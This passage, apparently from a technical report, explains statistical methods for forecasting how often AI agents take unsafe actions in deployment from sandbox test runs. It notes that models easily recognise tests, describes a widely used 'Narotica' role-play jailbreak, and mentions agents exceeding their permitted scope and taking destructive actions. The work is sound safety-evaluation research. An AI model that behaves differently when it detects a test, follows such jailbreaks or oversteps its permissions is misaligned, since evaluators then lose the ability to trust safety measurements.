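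More testing reduces the uncertainty slowly, and the developer would need about 1,800 coding runs without a failure to bring the coding cell's possible contribution below 0.1 points. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which 2,000 runs per model typically show no failure and so can't reveal whether fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) made failures rarer. The paper's method partly reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's output scores until failures are common enough to count, then calculates the original rate from that count. The method needs access to those scores, and the paper's example task, completing one expression, is much simpler than an agent session.

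Another approach starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before any testing. If all rates from 0% to 100% are equally plausible, 250 safe runs give an average estimate of 1/252, or 0.4%. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.2%. One estimate is twice the other, and the test results offer little help in choosing between the priors. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore run their calculation over a range of priors and report the highest and lowest results.

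### Borrowing information from other cells

Results from similar cells can also supply the prior. An agent that often misuses write access when it configures software is more likely to misuse it when it manages files, so the configuration runs can help estimate the file-management rate even if the sandbox has only three file-management runs. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little proposed in 1997 for opinion surveys, uses a regression model to share information between cells in this way.

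For a yes-or-no outcome, as *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) explains, MRP has two stages. The first fits a regression to all the runs at once. For agents it might be

log( θₖ / (1 − θₖ) ) = β + α[task] + α[length] + α[access]

where θₖ is the model's estimate of the rate in cell k, β sets the general level, and each α is an adjustment for the cell's task type, session length or level of access. The model assumes that the adjustments for a feature come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and it estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. If task types differ little, the spread is small and their adjustments stay close to zero. The second stage is ordinary post-stratification with θₖ in place of aₖ.

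Si gives an approximation that shows what the first stage does. In the simplest version, with no features to tell the cells apart,

θₖ ≈ (aₖ + δₖ ā) / (1 + δₖ), with δₖ = σₖ² / (nₖ τ²)

Here ā is the raw rate over all runs, σₖ² is the variance between runs within the cell, and τ² is the variance between the cells' true rates. The estimate lies between the cell's own rate and the overall rate, and it is closer to the overall rate when the cell has few runs. If ā = 10%, σₖ² = 0.09 and the standard deviation between cells (τ) is 9 percentage points, a cell with 10 runs, all safe, gets an estimate of 5.3%, and a cell with 250 runs, all safe, gets 0.4%. As the number of runs grows further, the estimate approaches the cell's own rate. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) points out that ordinary post-stratification is the extreme case in which cells share no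 information.

The danger is over-smoothing. In the example with four task types, every cell has 250 runs. If σₖ² is also the same in each, so is δ, and the overall estimate becomes

(4.3% + δ × 10%) / (1 + δ)

With τ at 9 points, δ is 0.04 and the estimate is 4.5%. If the model wrongly set τ to 2 points, δ would be 0.9 and the estimate would be 7.0%. Smoothing too much brings back much of the error that reweighting was supposed to remove. It also makes the worst cell, managing files, look safer by lowering its rate from 22% to about 16%.

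Si re-examined two studies in which MRP did worse than other methods, and found that the features were only weakly related to the outcome, so the model underestimated how much the cells differed. With better features, the model pulls each cell's estimate towards the rate that the regression predicts for that cell rather than towards the overall average. A model can also use known relationships between categories, as *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) proposes. For session length, this could mean that the estimate for sessions of 30 to 60 minutes draws more on data from neighbouring bands than on data from sessions of under a minute.

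Si also tested MRP on simulated surveys where the true values were known. When the model was correct, MRP did best, but it improved estimates for small subgroups much more than the overall average. Leaving out cells with no respondents gave small standard errors and intervals that missed the true value too often. The review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) adds that nobody has shown MRP to be doubly robust, meaning that the estimate would stay right if either the model of outcomes or the model of inclusion were wrong. A developer with four cells of 250 runs therefore has little reason to use MRP, though there may be no better option for 240 cells of about four runs each.

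Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a method similar to MRP for language models. They group tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as basic Python. When a subdomain has few results, its estimate also uses results from other subdomains in the same domain, but not from other domains. They then weight the estimates by usage share. They had no usage data, so they tested the method on four question sets and used the size of each set as its share. They exclude agents because memory and tools can make the outcome of one task depend on the previous one. Resetting the sandbox after every session removes this problem when the unit is a session, but not when it is a tool call.

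### Weighting a chat benchmark by real requests

Yu and colleagues apply this weighting to published safety results by multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by how common that kind is in real chats. They count a failure whenever the model does not refuse a harmful test prompt. The test results come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 5,694 prompts covering 314 kinds of risk. The real chats come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a set of about a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from users of a free chatbot who agreed to publish them.

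The result is a historical illustration. The 20 models date from 2023 and 2024, the chats were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and none of the models acted as an agent. For Claude 3 Haiku, one of the safer models in the set, the figures are:

| Category | Not refused in AIR-Bench | Share in WildChat | Product, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
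| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The main table in Yu and colleagues' paper swaps the results for the last two categories, so harmful replies about violence appear more common than requests about violence. The appendix has the correct values.

Sexual content has a failure rate only slightly above that of violence but nearly ten times the weighted frequency. Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category, where every model gets the same weight, but not for the total. Claude 3 Opus refused 84% of all AIR-Bench prompts and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 71%. Yet the weighted failure rates for the four categories add up to about 2.0% for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, because Llama refused more of the sexual prompts.

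These products measure what they appear to measure only if the test prompts and the real chats in a category are the same kind of request, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Zeng and colleagues had language models write prompts whose harmful intention would be clear to a human reader, then reworded them in unusual dialects or with claims of support from authorities. Zhao and colleagues' shares come from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text for its content, regardless of the user's intent. The tool may give the same flag to a sexual scene in a story and a request for sexual images of a real person. It may also give the same flag to a person describing their own wish to self-harm and a person asking for methods, though a refusal could be the wrong response to the person describing the wish.

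The real chats also include attacks that AIR-Bench lacks. One prompt telling the chatbot to play an unrestricted character called Narotica appeared 3,903 times and produced flagged replies 62% of the time. AIR-Bench's standard rewordings include no such role-play.

The two sources also count different things. AIR-Bench scores a refusal 1, help with the harmful request 0 and anything ambiguous 0.5. Yu and colleagues' failure rate includes every reply scored below 1, so it counts evasive answers as harmful. In the usage data, Zhao and colleagues report that the moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages, 88.5% of them for sexual content. Those figures put flagged sexual content at 5.4% of users' messages, not 5.93%, so the category shares probably don't refer to users' messages alone.

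WildChat itself may not represent chatbot users in general. Zhao and colleagues think the service's anonymity may have attracted people with more toxic requests. They ran the same moderation tool on ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people chose to share, and it flagged 0.08% for sexual content. With that share, Claude 3 Haiku's 1,150 per 100,000 would become about 16. People may well avoid sharing such chats, so the figure for a typical service could fall between these two or outside them. Yu and colleagues say they want to show how much prevalence matters rather than give precise estimates, and their figures do show this.

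WildChat allows a rough check on the totals because it contains replies as well as requests. The version of GPT-3.5 behind 46% of the conversations has a weighted total of 3.3%, and the moderation tool flagged 5.18% of replies from all the chatbots. These figures are fairly close, but this is weak evidence that the categories match, because the four shares add up to 6.9% and any failure rate from 40% to 100% would give a total between 2.8% and 6.9%. A proper check would involve running the moderation tool on AIR-Bench's prompts and the AIR-Bench judge on a sample of the flagged chats, then comparing failure rates for requests that both tools put in the same category.

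## Importance weighting: weighting individual test runs

Post-stratification gives every run in a cell the same weight, and it fails when there are more combinations of features than runs to fill them. Importance weighting gives each run its own weight, calculated from all its recorded features. It can therefore use features that don't divide neatly into groups, such as the size of a project or the wording of a request. However, the developer usually has to estimate the weights, and a few runs with very large weights can determine the result.

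### From cells to single runs

Let p(x) be the density of situation x in the sandbox and q(x) its density in deployment. For a feature with separate categories, the density is simply a share. For a continuous feature, it measures how common values close to x are. The importance weight of a run with features x is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

so a run with a weight of 3 comes from a situation three times as common in deployment as in the sandbox. Let yᵢ be 1 if run i contained an unsafe action and 0 if it did not. With n runs,

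plain estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢ yᵢ

Situation x occurs with density p(x) in the sandbox and q(x) in deployment. Weighting each run by q(x) / p(x) makes a situation count as much as it does in deployment, because p(x) × q(x) / p(x) = q(x). If covariate shift and overlap both hold, the weighted estimate approaches the deployment rate as the number of runs grows.

Post-stratification is the special case in which x records only the cell. Every run in cell k then has the weight qₖ / pₖ. There are n pₖ such runs and a fraction aₖ of them are unsafe, so together they contribute qₖ aₖ, and the total over all cells is Σ qₖ aₖ. In the earlier example with 250 sessions of each of four task types, the weights are 2.4 for writing code, 1.0 for data analysis, 0.48 for configuring software and 0.12 for managing files. The result is the same 4.3% as before:

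(5 × 2.4 + 10 × 1.0 + 30 × 0.48 + 55 × 0.12) / 1,000 = 4.3%

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

With many features, most combinations appear once or never, so estimating p(x) and q(x) separately works badly. A classifier can estimate their ratio directly. The developer pools the sandbox runs with a sample of deployment sessions, marks where each record came from, and trains the classifier to tell the two sources apart. Let e(x) be its estimate of the probability that a record with features x comes from the sandbox. With n sandbox runs and m deployment sessions,

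w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x) × n / m

The first factor is the odds that the record comes from deployment. The second corrects for the sizes of the two samples, since adding deployment sessions to the pool would raise those odds for every record.

Suppose the developer adds 4,000 real sessions to the 1,000 sandbox runs in the example. Coding accounts for 2,400 of the real sessions and 250 of the sandbox runs, so a good classifier gives a coding record a 9.4% probability of coming from the sandbox. The odds that the record came from deployment are therefore 9.6 to 1, and multiplying 9.6 by 1,000/4,000 gives the correct weight of 2.4. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which applies the method to consumer panels simulated by language models, leaves out the factor n/m, but it later divides each weight by the sum of the weights, which cancels any constant factor.

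Nobody has to label whether the agent misbehaved in the deployment sessions. But the developer needs the same features for each session as for each sandbox run, so published percentages are not enough.

A classifier can be accurate and still give bad weights. The weights depend on its probabilities, and a small error in a low probability can change the weight a lot. If e(x) should be 2% but the classifier gives 1%, the odds rise from 49 to 99 and the weight roughly doubles. A classifier that always recognises sandbox runs is also useless, because it gives them all a weight close to zero.

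Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked a language model to classify records as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. If such a sign doesn't affect how safely the agent acts, the developer should leave it out of x, because including it makes usable runs look irrelevant.

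*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022), an early study of image and text classifiers, built a method around this advice. The user writes a few yes-or-no features that probably matter, and the method estimates weights from those features alone. In one test, 1% of the labelled photographs were blurry, compared with 30% of the target photographs. The unweighted accuracy was off by an average of 1.74 percentage points. Weights from a classifier that used general image features reduced the error to 0.53 points, and weights based only on blurriness reduced it to 0.16.

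On a set of online comments, the general classifier did better, with an error of 0.03 points against 0.12. It did worse in a harder test, which moved from one collection of sentence pairs to a much more varied one. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the unweighted estimate was off by 3.0 points, the general classifier by 3.7 and Mandoline by 1.6. Weighting on everything can therefore make an estimate less accurate than not weighting. The study tested systems much simpler than today's agents, and it measured their accuracy, not the safety of their actions.

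### Self-normalised estimates and effective sample size

Estimated weights rarely average exactly 1. If they average 1.2, the plain estimate for an agent that was unsafe in every run is 120%. Dividing by the total weight solves this:

self-normalised estimate = Σ wᵢ yᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The self-normalised estimate always lies between 0% and 100%, and an error that multiplies every weight by the same factor does not change it. It has a small bias that shrinks as the number of runs grows, whereas the plain estimate is unbiased if the weights are exactly right. In the four-task example the weights average 1, so the two estimates are equal. The self-normalised estimate is usually the safer choice when the weights come from a classifier.

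Unequal weights make the estimate less precise because it depends more on some runs than on others. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals n when all the weights are the same. In the example the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 250 × (2.4² + 1.0² + 0.48² + 0.12²) ≈ 1,751, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,751 ≈ 571. By this measure, weighting loses about 43% of the sample.

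The formula ignores which runs were unsafe, so it is a rough guide. With 571 equally weighted runs and an unsafe rate of 4.3%, the standard error would be 0.85 percentage points. The standard error calculated earlier for this example was 0.67 points, equivalent to about 920 equally weighted runs. The formula overstates the loss of precision here because the runs with the largest weights are coding runs, which are rarely unsafe, so their results vary little. When the unsafe runs have large weights, the formula understates the loss, and by a much larger margin.

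### When one unsafe run decides the estimate

Suppose 999 runs are safe and have a weight of 1, and one unsafe run has a weight of 40. The unsafe run raises the plain estimate from zero to 40/1,000, or 4%. In the four-task example, no single run can move the estimate by more than 0.24 percentage points.

The effective sample size here is 1,039² / (999 + 40²) ≈ 415, which suggests a standard error of about 0.9 points. A better formula takes account of which runs were unsafe. With θ as the self-normalised estimate, here 3.8%,

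standard error ≈ √( Σ wᵢ² (yᵢ − θ)² ) / Σ wᵢ

This gives 3.7 points, nearly as large as the estimate. Large weights are a bigger problem when failures are rare, because there are too few unsafe runs for their weights to average out.

A run would get a weight of 40 if, for example, its situation made up 0.1% of sandbox runs and 4% of deployment. If the agent is unsafe in half of such sessions, they account for 2 percentage points of the true unsafe rate. A sandbox of 1,000 runs with only one of this kind would estimate their contribution as either 0 or 4 points. If the developer draws tasks at random, a sandbox of that size has a 37% chance of containing none. The effective sample size would then look misleadingly high, because the run with the large weight would be missing.

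Both kinds of error occur in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. The method alters a model to make its failures more common, and one of its two estimates reweights those failures by how likely the original model was to write the same text. For one coding task, that estimate was 11 times the rate found by direct counting, although the direct count included only five failures. For another task, the altered model wrote none of the failing programs found by direct counting, and the estimate was about 77 times too low. These weights apply to what the model wrote, but the arithmetic is the same as for weighting the situations it faced.

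Weighting can also make rare failures easier to measure if the sandbox contains a larger share of risky situations than deployment does. Williams and colleagues, who suggest this as future work, note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. Suppose all such failures come from one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 deployment conversations and goes wrong 1 time in 1,000. If the developer draws half of the million from this kind, about 500 failures should appear, each with a weight of 0.0002. These weights are so small that no single failure can move the estimate much.

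Sandboxes built from risky tasks already have this advantage if their builders guessed correctly where failures come from. The large weights then fall on ordinary tasks, which are underrepresented in the sandbox. These weights do little harm if the agent is nearly always safe on those tasks, but an unexpected failure there can dominate the estimate.

### Clipping and what it costs

Clipping lowers every weight above a cap c to c. With a cap of 10, the unsafe run with a weight of 40 adds 1 percentage point to the estimate instead of 4. This makes the estimate less noisy, but it now reflects a mix in which that situation accounts for 1% of use instead of 4%. If the agent is unsafe in half of such sessions, their expected contribution falls from the correct 2 percentage points to 0.5.

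In the plain estimate, clipping can only lower the unsafe-action rate, because it reduces some contributions and increases none. For a safety estimate this is the wrong direction in which to err. The developer can limit the damage by also reporting how much of deployment the cap removed:

removed share = (1/n) Σ max(wᵢ − c, 0)

The removed share here is 30/1,000, or 3%. The unclipped estimate can exceed the clipped one by at most this much, so the clipped estimate of 1% is reported with a warning that the unclipped estimate could be as high as 4%.

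With self-normalisation, capping the weights can make the estimate too high or too low. In the four-task example, a cap of 1.5 affects only the coding runs. The plain estimate falls from 4.3% to 3.85%, while the self-normalised one rises to about 5.0%, because coding is the safest task and now counts for less. The effective sample size rises from 571 to 687, even though both estimates are less accurate. In the extreme case, setting every weight to 1 gives an effective sample size of 1,000 and returns the estimate to the raw rate of 10%.

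*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) reports a similar problem in assessing chat models using replies that another model had already written. The study weighted each reply by how much more likely the new model was to write it than the original model was. It used nearly 5,000 prompts and five set-ups, with GPT-5's scores as a stand-in for true quality. For the three set-ups that really differed from the original, the effective sample size was below 1% of the sample. For an exact copy of the original model, it was 26%, although it should have been 100%.

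A smoothing method more elaborate than clipping raised the effective sample sizes to between 82% and 99%, but the weighted estimates put pairs of set-ups in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to unreliable probabilities and to the original model rarely writing replies typical of the others. Another likely reason is that the smoothing removed most of the correction, since an effective sample size of 95% means the weights are almost equal.

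They also derive a limit on how precise weighting can be. If a kind of situation makes up a share α of deployment and β of the sandbox, then

standard error ≥ σ α / √(β n)

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome in any situation of that kind. For the situation with a weight of 40, α is 4%, β n is one run and σ is 0.5, so the limit is 2 percentage points. Smoothing the weights cannot remove this uncertainty without adding bias. But three more runs of that kind would halve it, which otherwise takes a sandbox four times the size. When clipping would affect only a few situations, running more tests of those situations is often the better solution.

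A developer can also limit the weights when designing the test. Li, Hays and colleagues point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) that mixing in some tasks from the deployment distribution guarantees a maximum weight. If a tenth of the tasks are a random sample of real use, then p(x) is at least q(x)/10 everywhere, and no weight can exceed 10. This limits the weights without the bias that capping them would introduce, but someone has to turn the real sessions into sandbox tasks.

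### Combining weights with a model of failure

Another way to use the features is to fit a model g(x) that predicts the probability of an unsafe action. The developer trains it on the sandbox runs, applies it to the deployment sessions and averages the predictions. This avoids large weights, but any mistake the model makes about common situations goes straight into the estimate. The doubly robust estimator uses both the model and the weights:

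doubly robust estimate = (1/m) Σⱼ g(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))

The first sum is over the m deployment sessions and gives the model's average prediction. The second is over the n sandbox runs and corrects that prediction for the model's average error, weighted to match deployment.

One of the two parts can be wrong without spoiling the result. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero in every situation, so wrong weights have nothing to distort. If the weights are right, the second sum removes whatever the model wrongly added in the first. With large samples, the remaining error is the sandbox average of

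(estimated weight − true weight) × (true rate − predicted rate)

and this product is zero if either factor is zero.

In the four-task example, if a crude model predicts 10% for every task, the first sum is 10%. With the correct weights, the second is −5.7 points, so the two add up to the correct rate of 4.3%. If the weights and the model are both slightly wrong about coding, with a weight of 1.8 instead of 2.4 and a predicted rate of 3% instead of 2%, the plain weighted estimate is 0.3 points too low and the model's average prediction is 0.6 points too high. The doubly robust estimate is only 0.15 points too high.

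The protection is weakest when the sandbox has few runs of a situation that is common in deployment, because this shortage makes both the weights and the model unreliable. The method also still assumes covariate shift, since the weights and the model both rely on the agent behaving the same way in the sandbox and in deployment. If the only feature is which of a few cells a run falls in, the method gives the same result as post-stratification, because the errors of a model that uses each cell's observed rate cancel within the cell.

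The developer also has to avoid testing the model on its own training data. A flexible model can fit the few unsafe runs so closely that its errors disappear, which also removes the correction calculated from them. The standard solution, cross-fitting, splits the runs into groups and calculates the errors in each group using a model trained on the other groups. With ten unsafe runs split across five groups, each model would learn from only about eight unsafe runs, so it would probably be crude.

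A poor model can make the estimate noisier even when the weights are right. For this reason, *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026), which proposes safety tests for moving controllers from simulation to the real world, uses only clipped weights. Its guarantees also depend on the range of values the test statistic can take, and the doubly robust version would triple that range in every test.

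### Doubly robust estimates in practice

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with a safety outcome, although it covers chat replies, not agents. They estimate the average rating that a target population would give a chatbot's replies, using ratings from different people about different conversations, where some raters drop out. Their model of the ratings includes a score from a language model told to play a person with the rater's characteristics.

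One of their datasets, DICES, has 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of how harmful the reply was, on a scale of 1 to 4. The starting ratings are for conversations with a single type of harm, while the target conversations have several. Another dataset, PRISM, has 1,000 conversations rated for helpfulness from 1 to 100 by GPT-5 in place of human raters. The researchers varied the size of the mismatch, the number of missing ratings and the quality of the role-played scores. The table gives the average error and how often the 95% interval contained the true value.

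| Method | Error, helpfulness (1–100) | Interval correct | Error, harmfulness (1–4) | Interval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights in two steps | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights in one step | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

Weighting alone was less accurate than no correction on both datasets, and extremely inaccurate for helpfulness. The doubly robust estimates had much smaller errors, but for harmfulness, even the better version gave intervals that were too narrow.

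The two doubly robust versions differ in how they estimate the weights. The two-step version estimates the density ratio and the chance that a rater finishes, then divides one by the other, which can produce huge weights when the chance is small. The one-step version looks directly for the best weights. Without the missing ratings, it chooses the function β that minimises

(sandbox average of β(x)²) − 2 × (deployment average of β(x))

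This expression equals the sandbox average of (β(x) − w(x))² minus a constant, so it is smallest when β equals the true weight w. A developer could use it instead of the classifier, with the same unlabelled data.

The doubly robust method did not help Landesberg and Narayan. It ranked 94.1% of pairs of set-ups correctly, compared with 94.4% when they had each set-up answer every prompt and scored the new replies. Their weights were so poor that the method's weighted correction mostly added noise. Agent developers can avoid this problem by running a new agent in the sandbox instead of reusing an old one's actions. They then need weights only for the situations. The study measured the quality of chat replies and did not test agents or safety.

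A related method helps when reliable labels are expensive. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine a few reliable labels with cheap scores for every item, such as those from a language model acting as judge. For a deployment rate, with one cheap score, their formula is

estimate = Y(reviewed) − β × (S(reviewed) − S(all))

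where Y is the weighted unsafe-action rate, S is the weighted average of the cheap score, and β is a coefficient estimated from the data. Suppose people review 200 of 1,000 runs and find a weighted rate of 5%. With the same weights, the judge flags 9% of the reviewed runs but only 7% of all runs, so the reviewed runs were probably a little worse than average. If β is 0.5, the estimate falls to 4%. A judge that flags too many runs does no harm, because its bias affects both averages equally.

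Zhang and colleagues tested a version that estimates accuracy separately for each kind of question, such as each level of difficulty. On eight question-answering benchmarks, its mean squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate using only the reliable labels. They give a proof for the deployment-weighted formula, which assumes that the weights are known and bounded, but they did not test the formula experimentally. Their experiments also did not include agents or safety outcomes.

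### A test on coding agents

Li and colleagues applied importance weights to records of real agents. They estimate how likely the next session is to contain a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed, and the developer stops testing once an upper bound on that probability is low enough. They used 4,961 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. A language model identified failures in these sessions, and they grouped the failures into 538 kinds. The failures were problems of any sort in the agent's work, so this is only partly a safety outcome.

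One simulation drew short sessions twice as often as long ones, as might happen if long sessions cost more to check. It then weighted each newly found kind of failure by the ratio of the two sampling probabilities. In 98.0% of the simulated test series, the upper bound stayed above the true probability the whole time, against a target of 95%. The skewed sampling delayed the decision to stop by roughly 100 to 200 sessions on average.

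This was an easy case for weighting. Li and colleagues chose the sampling probabilities themselves, so they knew the weights exactly, and no weight could exceed 2. If half of the sessions were short, the weights would be 0.75 and 1.5, and the effective sample size would be 89% of the sample. The skewed sample and its target also came from the same real sessions, which guaranteed covariate shift and overlap, but a sandbox doesn't guarantee either one.

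Before relying on weights for a forecast, a developer can test the method on real sessions that someone has already checked for unsafe actions, using an earlier agent's sessions if necessary. The developer draws a sample as skewed as the sandbox, estimates the weights with a classifier as if the skew were unknown, and compares the sample's weighted rate of unsafe actions with the true rate across all the sessions. A large error would mean that the features or the classifier need work, because the agent's behaviour is the same in the sample and the full set.

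## Session length and tool use as weighting variables

A user's request fixes the type of task before the agent starts, but session length and tool use depend partly on what the agent does afterwards. They can therefore be results of safe or unsafe behaviour as well as causes of it, so weighting sandbox runs by them can remove part of the behaviour the developer wants to measure.

### How behaviour affects length

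Suppose a developer runs an agent in 1,000 sandbox sessions whose tasks already match deployment. In 600 of them the agent notices a danger and stops early without doing anything unsafe. In the other 400 it carries on, and 100 of these long sessions contain an unsafe action. The unsafe-action rate is 10% of sessions, and because the tasks match, 10% is also the correct forecast. But the usage logs come from an earlier model that noticed fewer dangers, and 80% of the logged sessions are long. Weighting by length gives

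0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 0% = 20%

The estimate doubles because the weights replace the new agent's habit of stopping with the old agent's habit of carrying on.

The error can also go the other way. If 90% of the logged sessions were short because users mostly asked for small jobs, the same weighting would give 2.5%. It would apply to small jobs the 0% rate from sessions where the agent stopped at a danger, although nobody had measured the rate for small jobs.

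Some short runs are among the most harmful. In SABER, a run ends when the model stops calling tools, runs out of steps, or hits an error that prevents further work. Hu and colleagues note that such errors typically follow destructive actions that break the workspace. They record the safety outcome separately from the reason the run ended, so a developer can tell a cautious stop from a crash.

A misconfigured test setup can also lengthen a session. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 reports of agents that exceeded their permitted scope. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The agent tried to give up seven more times. The session would have been much shorter if the command had worked.

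Users also affect session length in deployment. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. The same agent may run for longer or shorter in a sandbox where nobody answers its questions or interrupts it.

### Which features can carry a weight

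| Feature | When it is settled | Suitable for weighting? |
|---|---|---|
| Request, task type, size of the project | Before the run | Yes, under covariate shift and overlap |
| Tools available, permissions, human approval | Before the run | Yes, if the sandbox offers the same access |
| Step limit, rules for summarising old messages | Before the run | Yes, but results may not carry over to other settings |
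| Steps taken, tools called, minutes, text produced | During the run | Only as a substitute for missing information about the task |
| Safe stops, errors, interruptions | During the run | No; they are outcomes to report |

Access to email, for example, is a condition of the test, while sending an email is something the agent does.

To see why observed length adds so little, let x be the features settled before the run and L the length. Weighting by both gives

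Σ q(x, L) × P(unsafe | x, L, sandbox)

If the agent behaves the same way in the sandbox and in deployment for each x, its session lengths for each x also match. Summing over length L then gives the same rate for x as leaving length out, so including length affects only the noise. If the lengths differ because the logs come from another model, including length distorts the rate, as in the 20% example.

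Weighting by session length can help when x is incomplete. Suppose x omits task size and the sandbox has too few large tasks. Long sessions then indicate large tasks, so weighting by length can partly correct the mix. This requires covariate shift to hold for x and L together, which is a reasonable assumption if length mostly reflects the task, but a poor one if it mostly reflects how cautious the agent is.

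A developer testing an unreleased agent has logs only from earlier models, and the session lengths in those logs can go out of date quickly. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

The developer can avoid this by running the earlier model once on every sandbox task and using its session length as the feature. The new agent cannot affect that length, and the earlier model also produced the session lengths in the logs. In the example, the earlier model would have long sessions on about 80% of the sandbox tasks, as it did in deployment, so all the weights would be about 1 and the estimate would stay at 10%. The method requires the earlier model to run for about as long in the sandbox as it did for real users. If that model is no longer available, the developer could instead use an estimate of how long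 each task would take a person.

### Converting between calls and sessions

If every tool call has the same chance r of being the first unsafe one, a session of n calls is unsafe with probability

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table uses a risk of 0.02% per call and an invented deployment mix of three session lengths.

| Calls in session | Risk per session | Share of sessions | Contribution (points) | Share of all calls |
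|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 90% | 0.180 | 49% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 9% | 0.090 | 24% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.095 | 27% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.365 | 100% |

About 0.36% of sessions are unsafe, and the longest 1% of sessions account for about a quarter of them. A sandbox with equal numbers of sessions at each of the three lengths would show a rate of 3.6%, ten times higher, even though the risk per call is identical. If the risk per call is constant, the developer can measure it at any mix of lengths and then calculate the rate of unsafe sessions from the lengths expected of the new agent in deployment. If the new agent needs half as many calls as its predecessor for the same work, its session rate will be about half as high.

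For sessions of n calls with a session rate of R, the per-call rate is r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). Sessions vary in length, and using the average for n (18.5 calls here) works at low per-call rates but overstates the session rate at high ones. At 0.02% per call, the average gives a session rate of 0.37%, which is close enough. It gives 17.0% instead of the correct 13.2% at 1% per call, because nearly every 500-call session is then unsafe, and the extra calls in those sessions raise the average length but hardly raise the session rate.

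Unsafe calls may also cluster within sessions. Suppose 1,000 equally long sessions contain 50,000 calls, of which 10 are unsafe. The rate per call is 0.02%. The rate per session is 1% if the ten calls occurred in ten different sessions, but 0.1% if an agent repeated the same mistake ten times in one session. To convert a per-call rate to a per-session rate, a developer should count only the first unsafe call in each session and the calls up to that point.

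Usage shares measured in tool calls also need converting to shares of sessions. Anthropic's sample of API tool calls, for instance, over-represents agents that make many calls. In the table, 500-call sessions account for 27% of calls but 1% of sessions. Dividing each share of calls by the number of calls per session, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the session shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. This works only if the developer can tell which calls belong to the same session.

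### When the risk per call changes

Risk may rise during a session as the agent gains access to more data or loses track of its instructions. It may fall if most dangers appear in the first few steps. Suppose the risk is 0.02% for each of the first 50 calls and then changes:

| Risk per call after call 50 | Risk of a 500-call session | Overall session rate | Share from longest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
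| 0.004% | 2.8% | 0.30% | 9% |
| 0.02% | 9.5% | 0.36% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 36.9% | 0.64% | 58% |

A sandbox that stopped every run at 50 calls would give the same results in all three cases.

Pooled results can show the risk per call falling over a session even when no task becomes safer. Suppose each call carries a constant risk of 1% in a tenth of the tasks and 0.01% in the rest. The average risk at the first call is about 0.11%. By call 200, most of the risky tasks have already gone wrong, so the average risk per call among the remaining sessions is about 0.025%.

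Researchers have met this problem when studying whether agents complete their tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. He later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because tasks with constant or even rising risks can produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty.

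Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task twice as long succeeds. A lower success rate on the longer task means the risk rises within tasks, and a higher rate means it falls. This comparison assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones.

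Zhao found signs of a rising risk of failure for five leading models in one release of public test data. In another release, the result depended on how the testers had obtained the human times. These results concern failed tasks, but developers could make the same comparison for unsafe actions by running each sandbox task several times.

### Runs that the sandbox cuts off

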